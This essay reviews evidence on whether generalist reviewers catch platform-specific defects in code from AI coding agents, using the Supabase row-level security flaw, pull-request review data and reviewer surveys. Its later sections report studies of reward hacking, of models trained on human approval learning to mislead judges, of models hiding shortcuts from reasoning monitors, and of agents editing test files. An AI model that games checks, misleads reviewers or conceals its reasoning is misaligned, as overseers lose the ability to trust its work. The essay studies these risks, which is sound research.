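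Khan and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance doesn't measure code quality. With platform-specific defects, a higher acceptance rate can even accompany worse code. Suppose agents submit 100 changes on each of two platforms, and 10 in each group contain a defect. Reviewers on the first platform recognise and reject eight of the defective changes, while reviewers on the second recognise and reject one. If they accept everything else, the first platform has a 92% acceptance rate and two defects in its code, while the second has a 99% acceptance rate and nine defects.

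Rejection is also a poor measure of defects. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes by four agents and found no clear reason for about half of the rejections. Another 17.3% were closed after inactivity, and 7.5% failed because the agent broke down or became unreachable. Only 5.6% were clearly incorrect or incomplete, and 6.9% failed automated builds or tests.

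### A database open to strangers

The Supabase case comes closer to a real count. Lovable, which builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, often uses Supabase to store their data. In many web applications, the browser asks the application's server for data, and the server decides what to send. Lovable's applications instead send requests from the browser straight to the database, using a key that anyone can read. Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that these applications rely entirely on row-level security, a set of database rules about who may read or change which rows.

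Take a made-up application that shows users their own email address. The browser might send this request:

```
GET /rest/v1/users?select=email&id=eq.MY_ID
```

The application works as intended. But an attacker can copy the request and change it:

```
GET /rest/v1/users?select=*
```

If the table has no row-level security, the database returns everything in it. The code that created the table might be:

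```
create table users (id uuid, email text, payment_status text);
```

What's missing is something like this:

```
alter table users enable row level security;
create policy "own row" on users for select
  to authenticated using (auth.uid() = id);
```

The first statement turns on row-level security. The second lets logged-in users read only the row with their own ID.

According to Palmer, Supabase turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its visual editor, but not for tables created with SQL. A coding agent would normally use SQL. A reviewer who had only used the visual editor might assume the table was protected, and nothing in the diff would show that it wasn't. Trying out the application wouldn't reveal the problem either, because users would see exactly what they should.

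*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer found the problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer first thought the mistake was the exposed key, but Supabase makes that key public by design. A generalist reviewer could easily object to the key too and overlook the missing rule.

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in a Lovable showcase and tried to make their databases return whole tables. It found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 (10.3%) of the projects. The true share could be higher, because the script didn't log in or look beyond the homepage. It could also be lower, because some tables may have been meant for the public, and Palmer doesn't explain how the script excluded those. The showcase also isn't a random sample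 of Lovable's projects.

Adding some protection didn't always solve the problem. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, row-level security appeared to work for logged-in users, but removing the login information from a request gave access to everything. Palmer could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

Palmer and Low worked at Replit, which has a competing product, but an engineer at Palantir independently found and demonstrated the same problem. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database (NVD), marks it as disputed and reports that Lovable holds customers responsible for protecting their applications' data. The dispute does not concern whether strangers could read the tables.

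This is the best evidence for premise 3, because a single missing platform setting apparently affected about a tenth of the projects examined. It doesn't show that reviewers would have missed the defect, since many of these applications probably had no code review. The evidence is also old and covers only one product. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) lists a Supabase tool that lets agents retrieve security warnings, including those about missing row-level rules, so an agent that uses it should now catch the simplest version of the mistake.

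*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, 182 of which had at least one vulnerability. Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, affected 64%. But this category also includes checks missing from an application's own code, which a generalist could spot, so the 64% isn't a rate of platform-specific defects.

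### Tracing bugs to the changes that caused them

The best evidence against premise 3 is that agents' code doesn't seem to cause more bugs than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same popular Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts, and in every part a smaller share of the agents' pull requests introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still negligible in size.

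To find the bugs, the researchers searched for later commits with words such as "crash" or "fix" in their descriptions. For each fix, a program then found the commit that had last edited the affected lines before the fix. In an earlier evaluation that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, only 39% of the commits this method flagged had caused a bug, and it found 67% of the commits that had caused one.

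Such errors can hide a real difference. Suppose 10% of one group's pull requests and 15% of the other's cause bugs. If the method correctly flags 67% of these pull requests and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones, the measured rates will be about 20% and 23%. With an average of roughly 570 pull requests per group in each part, a gap that small would usually not be statistically significant. The errors could equally hide a larger advantage for agents.

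The two groups also did different kinds of work. Documentation, dependencies and testing were among the agents' most common tasks, and changes to documentation rarely cause bugs. The researchers matched pull requests by project and period but not by task. They included only merged changes, so the results don't show how many defects reviewers had already stopped.

The study provides even less evidence about platforms. It covers only Python, which hides many differences between operating systems, and it doesn't separate bugs by platform. The data end in November 2025, so developers had only months to find most defects. Tracing changed lines also works poorly when the original mistake was to leave something out. A developer could fix an unprotected Supabase table by adding the missing statements, and the method would then have no old line to trace. The results are good evidence that, in projects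 like these, agents don't cause many more ordinary bugs than people do, but they can't rule out a problem with platform-specific defects.

### Moving code between Linux and Windows

The closest measurement by platform as of late 2026 is *OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents adapt code to another operating system. The researchers ran the tests of 111 projects that work on both Linux and Windows on each system. Code that ran on only one was a candidate for being platform-specific. After a language model and people had checked these candidates, the researchers removed the code for one system and asked agents to restore support for it. This produced 91 tasks for Linux and 49 for Windows.

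An agent succeeded only if its change passed the tests on the target system and broke nothing on the other one. The best combination of model and tools solved 24 of the 91 Linux tasks (26.4%), and the best on Windows solved 10 of 49 (20.4%). The gap between Linux and Windows may not be meaningful, because there were so few tasks and the tools differed between systems.

Checking the code on the second system substantially affected the results. Jin and colleagues explain that tests on Windows can't run code that the compiler includes only on Linux, so an agent can pass every Windows test while breaking the Linux version, for example by removing a guard. The effect of this check is direct evidence that agents write platform-specific defects, at least when they can see only one of the systems.

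But the failure rate of about 75% doesn't measure how often agents' ordinary changes contain such a defect. The removed code averaged 271 lines across seven files, and a single failed test made the whole attempt a failure. Agents could take at most 100 steps, and the models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the newest. Many of the failures would be obvious to any reviewer whose project runs its tests on both systems.

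### When the model knows more than the reviewer

A current model may also have more expertise in a platform than the person reviewing its code. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that an AI agent wrote from scratch, along with the assembler, compiler and linker that turn its source code into a working program. Few programmers could do that, and most generalist reviewers could add little to such a model's knowledge of how operating systems work.

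The agent could test its work against a clear standard, which agents often can't do on other projects. It changed the code, ran a check and repeated this until the check passed. The agents in OS-Bench had to work with two existing systems and could run only one. Their low scores are compatible with the success of TinyMonOS if agents make platform errors more because they can't test their code than because they lack knowledge.

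Agents, like reviewers, can also fail to apply what they have learned. Supabase had documented row-level security well before Lovable generated applications without it, and a model would probably have explained it correctly if asked. According to the report that Palmer's team sent to Lovable, the generated projects could lack adequate rules unless the user requested them. Similarly, many reviewers in the registration experiment recognised MD5 as unsafe only when told to consider security. A generalist who doesn't know about row-level security won't think to ask for it, so the agent may leave it out for the reviewers who most need its help.

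## How people review AI-written code

Premise 4 is that the way people review AI-written code doesn't make up for what generalists don't know. Nobody seems to have counted how often generalists read a platform's documentation or call in a specialist when they review an agent's change. The available evidence covers how many of agents' changes get human review, what reviewers say they do differently when the author is an AI, and how people react to a label saying AI wrote the code.

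### How much human review there is

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% had a recorded review in which people took part.

These figures don't show whether people neglect agents' code in particular, because maintainers who merge an agent's changes without comment may do the same with their own developers' changes. In projects for which the researchers also had changes written by people, 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's.

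The share of agents' pull requests that were reviewed is 39% overall but 71% in the comparison because of the choice of projects. The projects in the comparison account for fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests, and they evidently review much more than the rest. By subtraction, about 74% of agents' pull requests in the other projects had no recorded review.

A second puzzle is that agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than people's, but much less likely to be reviewed only by people. Among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers for 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by people. The table recalculates these figures as shares of all pull requests in the comparison.

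| Who reviewed it | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

The last two rows add up to the share of reviews in which any person took part, 30.1% for agents' changes and 30.8% for people's. People took part about equally often, but they worked alongside AI reviewers more often when an agent had written the code.

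About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of their comments on changes written by people. This doesn't necessarily mean that people scrutinized agents' changes less. Someone who tells an agent to fix a problem on Windows has found a platform-specific defect, but the researchers' program would count that comment as steering, while it would count "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review.

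People went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code, according to a study by Zhong and colleagues cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The extra rounds could mean that reviewers read more closely or just that there was more to fix.

Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their figures don't count silent approvals as reviews. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and their data don't show what any reviewer knew about the platform. We can therefore conclude only that at most 30% of the agents' changes could have had written comments from a specialist.

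### An annotation lost from the Linux kernel

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk on using language models to help develop Linux. One example was a change merged for version 6.15 of the kernel. A language model had written the whole change, including its description, according to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025). Levin had reviewed and tested the code before submitting it, but the maintainer who accepted it didn't know that a model had written it.

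The change replaced a hand-built hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly, with the kernel's standard version. Readers of Corbet's article soon noticed a problem in these two lines, slightly shortened here:

```
- event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;
+ DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

The new line is missing the annotation `__read_mostly`, which puts data that the kernel reads often but rarely changes into a separate section of memory. This can affect speed because processor cores keep copies of memory in small blocks. When one core changes anything in a block, the other cores have to fetch the block again, even if the part they use didn't change. Separating rarely changed data from frequently changed data avoids some of these fetches.

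Without the annotation, the kernel still gives the right results, so an ordinary test would pass. The kernel also has a version of the standard table that keeps the annotation, but the model didn't use that version.

The maintainer, commenting under the name nevets, explained the oversight by saying that Levin appeared to be the author and wouldn't have removed the annotation lightly "without mentioning it" (nevets, 2025, *ReviewGPT*). The maintainer first thought the removal was a bug, because the kernel rarely changes this table after startup. But the table is used only for the output of tracing, which records what the kernel is doing, and speed isn't critical there. On reflection, nevets thought the annotation could probably be removed, though in a separate change.

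Another reader also expected little harm, because the table is large and only its two ends can share a block with other data. The case matters mainly because of who missed the removal. The maintainer missed it, but understood the annotation well enough to judge its effect as soon as someone pointed out the removal. Levin, who wrote `hashtable.h`, the file that defines the standard table, also missed it.

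Lack of platform knowledge can't explain this. The two specialists knew the relevant fact, and the diff showed that `__read_mostly` had been removed, but neither stopped to consider it. This counts against the assumption that specialists do noticeably better than generalists. A generalist who had never seen `__read_mostly` might even have asked why it was gone, or might have assumed that the new line did the same job.

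The maintainer had relied on the author's reputation. That is normally sensible, because an expert who removes an annotation without comment probably has a reason, but the inference fails if the expert didn't write the line. One of Corbet's readers, excors, made the related argument that reviewers learn from experience which mistakes well-meaning people make, so they may not look for the different mistakes that models make.

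In another comment, nevets said that if they had known a model wrote the whole change, they would have looked more closely and caught the removal. That is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight. The episode started a debate about disclosure, which Corbet (2025) describes in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. Most developers in the debate seemed to want the change itself to record LLM use. One objected that the information matters only during review, and another expected some people to use the tools without disclosing it, whatever the rules said.

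### What reviewers say they do differently

Reviewers who distrust AI-written code may check it more carefully than a colleague's. Two October 2026 papers by Rahman, Alam and colleagues report what reviewers say about this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* covers trust and evidence, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers workload and the conditions under which reviewers take on a change. Both describe 239 practitioners from 31 countries and give identical response counts, so they apparently draw on a single survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

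Most respondents (78%) had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. The table shows some of the answers from the first paper.

| Answer | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Size of the change affects trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
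| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents clearly distrusted AI-written changes, though about a third trusted them as much as people's changes or more. The way they respond to that distrust may not expose a platform-specific defect. Reasoning through all critical cases works only for cases the reviewer can think of. A Linux programmer reviewing Git's original check for `.git` might consider an empty name or a very long one but never think of `.Git`. Running the test suite on a Mac could reveal a problem the reviewer hadn't imagined, but only if the suite included that name.

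More respondents said they run or inspect tests to check complicated logic in AI-written changes (65%) than in people's changes (52%). Running the code locally also ranked slightly higher among eight activities by time spent, at about fifth for AI-written changes and about sixth for people's. One respondent wrote, "I now routinely run AI changes locally and inspect the tests myself". These checks should help with defects that have obvious symptoms, provided the reviewer's machine resembles the one the code will run on.

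Respondents apparently didn't do more checking overall when the logic was written by AI. They chose an average of 3.0 ways to check complicated logic written by people and 2.9 for logic written by AI. For AI-written logic, they shifted from trusting the author's reasoning and asking for clarification towards tests and, less often, rewriting part of the logic themselves.

In the second paper, Rahman and colleagues report how many respondents would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed automated tests. For refactoring, which is meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% said they would if a person wrote it and only 20% if an AI did. Few said they would accept concurrent code (12% from a person, 11% from an AI) or security-sensitive code (8% and 5%) this way.

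That wariness is less useful when a platform-specific defect appears in a change that doesn't look risky. The regreSSHion flaw arose in a revision of OpenSSH's logging code that a reviewer could easily have taken for routine restructuring. Asking for more explanation might not have exposed the flaw either, since an accurate explanation of the new logging functions could have omitted signal handlers.

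The survey may also exaggerate the difference. Respondents always saw the question about people's changes before the one about AI, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. The questions about willingness also differed slightly in wording, and Rahman and colleagues call the reported differences upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The survey also relies on self-reports, and reviewers can overstate how thorough they are. Most reviewers in Braz and Bacchelli's survey said they always consider security, but in the registration experiment almost nobody without a security instruction noticed the log message.

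### Does distrust find defects?

A distrustful reviewer may read more closely or may just reject more changes. Suppose a generalist can't recognise any platform-specific defects and rejects one in five of an agent's changes at random. This will stop about a fifth of both the defective changes and the sound ones, but the reviewer's detection rate is zero because they haven't reported any defects. The agent may then resubmit a rejected change with a better description without fixing the defect.

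*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, the participants compared two patches, chose the better one and explained why. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their minds. In fact, language models had written all eight patches.

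After excluding participants who had withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, the researchers were left with 93 people and 372 choices. Participants switched patches 17% of the time when they learned that "AI" had written their choice, and 6% of the time when they learned that "a person" had. The AI label therefore turned some participants against patches they had just preferred. More than 70% of the explanations participants gave after the reveal didn't mention who had written the patches.

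The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched twice in 28 choices under either label, but 14 people are too few to show that professionals in general don't care about the label. When explaining their first choice, professionals mentioned security less often than students (27% of explanations versus 49%) and good coding practices more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the patches were correct because they knew both had passed the tests.

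The experiment measures whether people accepted patches, not whether they could detect defects. The researchers had tested every patch and checked by hand that it fixed the vulnerability without changing what the program did, so someone who switched had not avoided a known defect.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some revisions were incorrect, and the experiment varied the code's complexity and whether a label named a person or an AI as the author. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, while greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

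A smaller laboratory study by Tang and colleagues is more encouraging. In it, 28 students had to check and repair code written by a language model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those who knew where the code came from searched and verified more, and their mental workload increased. Rahman and colleagues add that some measures of performance improved. But the students' task was to repair code, so they presumably expected mistakes, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether there is anything to repair.

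An "AI wrote this" label can sometimes make people work harder, but none of these experiments shows that it helps reviewers find platform-specific defects. It probably works like the security instruction in the registration experiment, but less well, because reviewers don't learn from it what kind of problem to look for. Like that instruction, it should mainly help people who already know the relevant fact but haven't thought to apply it.

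If so, distrust could even widen the gap between specialists and generalists. A suspicious Supabase specialist would probably check a new table for row-level security, while an equally suspicious generalist might object to the public key instead and approve the unprotected table once somebody had explained the key. This is an inference from how these defects work, since no experiment has compared the two groups.

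### More changes to review

Carefully checking code they distrust takes reviewers time, and they seem to have less time for each change. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits if human review looks overloaded.

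Half of the respondents said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45% of respondents. The sponsor's influence probably doesn't fully explain the direction of these answers, because 78% of respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey, which had public research funding, also reported more pull requests to review. Larger pull requests matter because Chromium OS reviewers were less likely to catch vulnerabilities in changes that touched more directories.

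In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. In open-source projects, only 16% of agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on opinions about organisations' practices and the second on written GitHub comments, which leave out approvals without a comment. Companies may also require review more often than open-source projects do.

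In the survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Understanding the intent is often enough to spot a design that won't work, but it wouldn't have revealed the flaw in Git's check, because the intent of that check was sound.

The best evidence that reviewers are coping comes from a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers there and found that pull requests per developer doubled, but the share later reverted didn't rise. That share should have risen if overloaded reviewers had started approving obviously broken code. Because there were twice as many pull requests, the number of reverts still roughly doubled.

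A revert requires someone to notice a failure, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. Rare platform failures can escape at each of these steps:

- A failure may appear only during an attack or on a customer's machine.
- Its symptom may lead developers to the wrong cause, as the crash on Arch Linux did in 2021.
- Developers may repair the defect without undoing the change, as Git's developers did.

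Serious platform-specific defects may also be too rare for revert rates to show that reviewers are missing more of them. In dotnet/runtime, maintainers reverted 0.8% of the changes that the agent hadn't written. Suppose that one change in a thousand contains such a defect, and that tired reviewers start letting through twice as many. Even if every one of these defects led to a revert, the rate would rise only to 0.9%. A slight improvement in ordinary code could hide that rise.

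Counting the defects that reach users would be more informative, especially if teams also recorded each defect's platform and cause. But only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations track these defects, while 30% said their organisations track how many AI tokens they use.

### Asking someone who knows

Premise 4 would fail most directly if generalists sent platform-sensitive changes to specialists. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available. 11.0% said they would ask another reviewer if a person wrote the change, and 16.5% if an AI did. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Many more said they would block the change until someone resolved the uncertainty. Blocking could eventually bring in a specialist, but the survey doesn't show how often that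 happens.

To check complicated logic, 71% of respondents would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. A human author who has worked on a platform for years can sometimes supply the fact that a generalist reviewer lacks, whereas the person who prompted the AI may know as little about the platform as the reviewer does. Corbet reports that in the kernel debate, David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who can't explain their code and pass a reviewer's questions back to the tool that wrote it.

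That might not be so bad if the tool is reliable on platform details. Some survey respondents ask agents to explain suspicious logic, but someone has to suspect the logic first. If Git's check looks complete to everyone involved, nobody will ask the agent about file systems that ignore case.

Some reviewers ask for evidence that could expose a platform-specific defect even when they don't suspect one. In optional comments, respondents mentioned recordings from the actual hardware, checks of which version of an interface the code uses, and confirmation from someone responsible for the area. A third of the usable suggestions for team rules (57 of 171) called for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rehearsal of a database migration or a plan for undoing it. These ideas are promising, but nobody has measured how many teams follow them or which defects they catch.

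On this evidence, premise 4 probably holds for most teams. Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code, but they don't report seeking much more outside expertise, and Rahman and colleagues' results don't include reading the platform's documentation among the ways reviewers check code. The evidence is weak because it consists mostly of what people say they do. A study that recorded what generalists look up and whom they consult while reviewing agents' changes could still show that the premise is wrong.

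Individual teams may do better by deciding in advance which changes need an expert, but few seem to have done so. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 14% said their organisations have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

Kerner quotes Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, who suggests sending changes to payments, authorisation rules, database structures and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the code. This rule would have sent the unprotected Supabase table to someone who might have known about row-level security, but it would probably have left OpenSSH's logging change to any available reviewer.

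## When reviewers' approval is used to train the model

When a reviewer approves a defective change, the harm is normally limited to one project and its users. The harm could spread much further if an AI company used reviewers' approvals to train its models. Every project that used those models would then get code shaped by what the reviewers liked and what they missed.

Companies have for years trained models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The original model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would judge it correct, and the automatic score used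 in place of that person's judgement. Training directly raises only the automatic score.

It isn't clear whether any company rewards coding agents for approved pull requests, and recent research on training such agents often uses automated tests instead. But approvals are an obvious candidate for a reward signal, since GitHub already records them.

### An odd patch and a neat one

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. (The numbers here are invented.) One patch is correct but looks odd because it contains an extra guard for one platform, and reviewers approve it 85% of the time. The other is neat but fails on that platform. Reviewers rarely see the fault, so they approve this patch 90% of the time. If the model gets 1 point for an approval and none for a rejection, the correct patch averages 0.85 points and the faulty one 0.90, so training will make the model more likely to write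 the faulty patch.

A five-point difference is hard to notice in a dozen reviews, but it can have a large effect over thousands of ratings. A standard form of RLHF trains the model to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of the faulty patch by e^(0.05/β). A model that initially wrote each patch half the time would then write the faulty one 73% of the time if β is 0.05, and 99% of the time if β is 0.01.

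The effect of training on reviewers' approval depends on how often they detect the fault. Suppose reviewers approve the neat patch unless they notice its fault. A 90% approval rate then means that they detect the fault 10% of the time.

| Detection rate | Average reward for the faulty patch | Average reward for the correct patch | Patch that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 | Faulty |
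| 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Faulty |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 | Neither |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 | Correct |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.85 | Correct |

The turning point is 15% because reviewers wrongly reject the correct patch 15% of the time. Under these assumptions, the reward favours the faulty patch whenever reviewers catch the fault less often than they reject the correct code. Platform knowledge improves both rates, because a specialist is more likely to notice a missing guard and to understand why an odd-looking one is there. Git's developers evidently expected some readers to object to odd but correct code, since they added a comment defending their stricter check for `.git`.

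A detection rate of 15% may be hard to reach. In the registration experiment, only 3% of the reviewers without a security instruction noticed the log message.

### Ten students and ten minutes

The detection rate is fixed in the example, but training can also lower it. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to solve programming puzzles and had people judge its programs before and after the training. The judges were 10 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, all with Python experience. They had 10 minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers determined which programs were correct using a much fuller set of tests, averaging 34 per puzzle.

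| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that judges approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the model on reviewers' approval raised the share of programs that judges approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. Judges rejected about 70% of the incorrect programs before training and 52% afterwards, counting "unsure" as a rejection, as the study did. They spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the drop wasn't due to less effort.

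The incorrect programs were harder to catch after training. Some passed all three to five of a judge's tests, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Their logic was also harder to follow, and they had fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train the model on, so they rewarded it for passing each puzzle's two simplest tests instead of for winning human approval. They chose this substitute because judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between the judges themselves (0.63). The experiment therefore shows what can happen when training rewards passing a check that has much the same weakness as the reviewers.

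The judges also faced a different problem from a generalist reviewing platform-specific code. They were checking contest-style programming puzzles, and with enough time they could have found the errors without knowing anything about a platform. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest.

### Bugs in the experiment

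In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The worst problems affected a parallel experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all.

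Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of that experiment with a newer model and the full stories. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they did not see reward hacking (scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task). They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original paper shows how strong the effect is in practice.

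The programming result holds up better. The code cut off 30–35% of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues write in the LessWrong version of their critique that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human judging. Wen's team replied on LessWrong that many companies face similar length limits, and that real judges can't check long texts in a few minutes either.

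A control run in the original study also suggests that the bugs aren't the main explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all of a puzzle's tests, its programs became more accurate and it misled judges much less. The cut-off descriptions presumably affected that run too, so they can't easily explain the difference.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the study as the closest earlier result, and points out that only checking shows whether an answer that looks sourced really is. A neat patch also has to be checked to see whether it is correct, but the reviewer has to know what to check.

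However, models don't always learn to exploit a flawed check. In the coding experiments in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to do this very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Newer models may also be less likely to cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to do so on complex tasks. But models can still make platform-specific mistakes without cheating.

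### Training that acts on written reasoning

Google found a related effect when training acted directly on a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the size of this effect in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The estimate comes from a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

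During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But the model apparently didn't take fewer shortcuts, since features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had already reported a similar effect.

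Reviewers could have a similar influence without meaning to. In dotnet/runtime, the agent may note in a pull request that it couldn't test the Windows part of a change. If reviewers rejected changes with this note more often than changes without it, training on their approvals would teach the model to leave the note out even when the Windows part was still untested.

The analogy fails in other respects. The model in Google's run usually mentioned its shortcuts at first, so training could teach it to stop. An agent that has never learned that some file systems ignore case has no such knowledge to omit, and its reasoning about `.git` would look fine to most readers. A shortcut also earns the reward with less work, whereas a platform-specific defect earns extra reward only if the faulty code happens to look better than the correct code. Finally, code reviewers mainly judge the code itself, which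 they can run on the affected platform if they think to do so.

### Rewards that depend less on the reviewer

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for passing tests on the platform where the code will run. In the invented example, suppose a test exposes the fault half the time, and the model earns its point only if the patch passes both the test and the review. The faulty patch's average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.45. Wen and colleagues' control run also suggests that people are misled less when tests are thorough than when they are simple.

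But agents can earn rewards from tests without doing the work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists several ways this happened before its developers added defences, including reading the project's history (4.6–20.5% of cases) and editing the test files (2.4–19.4%). In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired loopholes in the tests during training. In their experiments, this cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. It also raised the share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 21.7% to 46.7%.

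This is an impressive result, but someone or something has to recognise that a test is incomplete. Git's original check would have passed every test if none had tried `.Git`, and the result would not have looked like cheating.

Another option is for specialists to rate a sample of the changes. Suppose that in the invented example they catch the fault 60% of the time and reject the correct patch 5% of the time. If every rating counts equally, training favours the correct patch once specialists do more than one in twelve reviews. Needing such a small share would be encouraging, since specialists are scarce, but nobody seems to have published a trial of this.

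The changes that specialists review should be chosen at random, and the model shouldn't be able to tell which ones they are. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that a model that can recognise safety training may learn to follow safety rules only during that training. A model might likewise learn to write careful platform code only for the kinds of change that specialists usually review.

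A company could also correct the reward later by subtracting points when an approved patch fails. In the example, if only 1% of approved faulty patches were ever discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 5.6 points for the correct patch to earn more. If half were discovered, 0.11 points would be enough. Baum analyses a similar trade-off for safety violations and warns that more training can make a model better at evading the monitor, in which case even a large penalty might stop working.

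Delayed corrections may also arrive too late or penalise the wrong code. RegreSSHion went undiscovered for more than three and a half years, by which time a company would probably have replaced the model several times. The method Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used to trace bugs mostly flags harmless commits, so a heavy penalty based on it would often fall on correct code. *RLHS* (2025) proposes to avoid the wait by showing judges simulated consequences before they rate an output. For platform-specific defects, this would help only if the simulation reproduced the platform's behaviour.

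### Ignorance or adaptation to the judge

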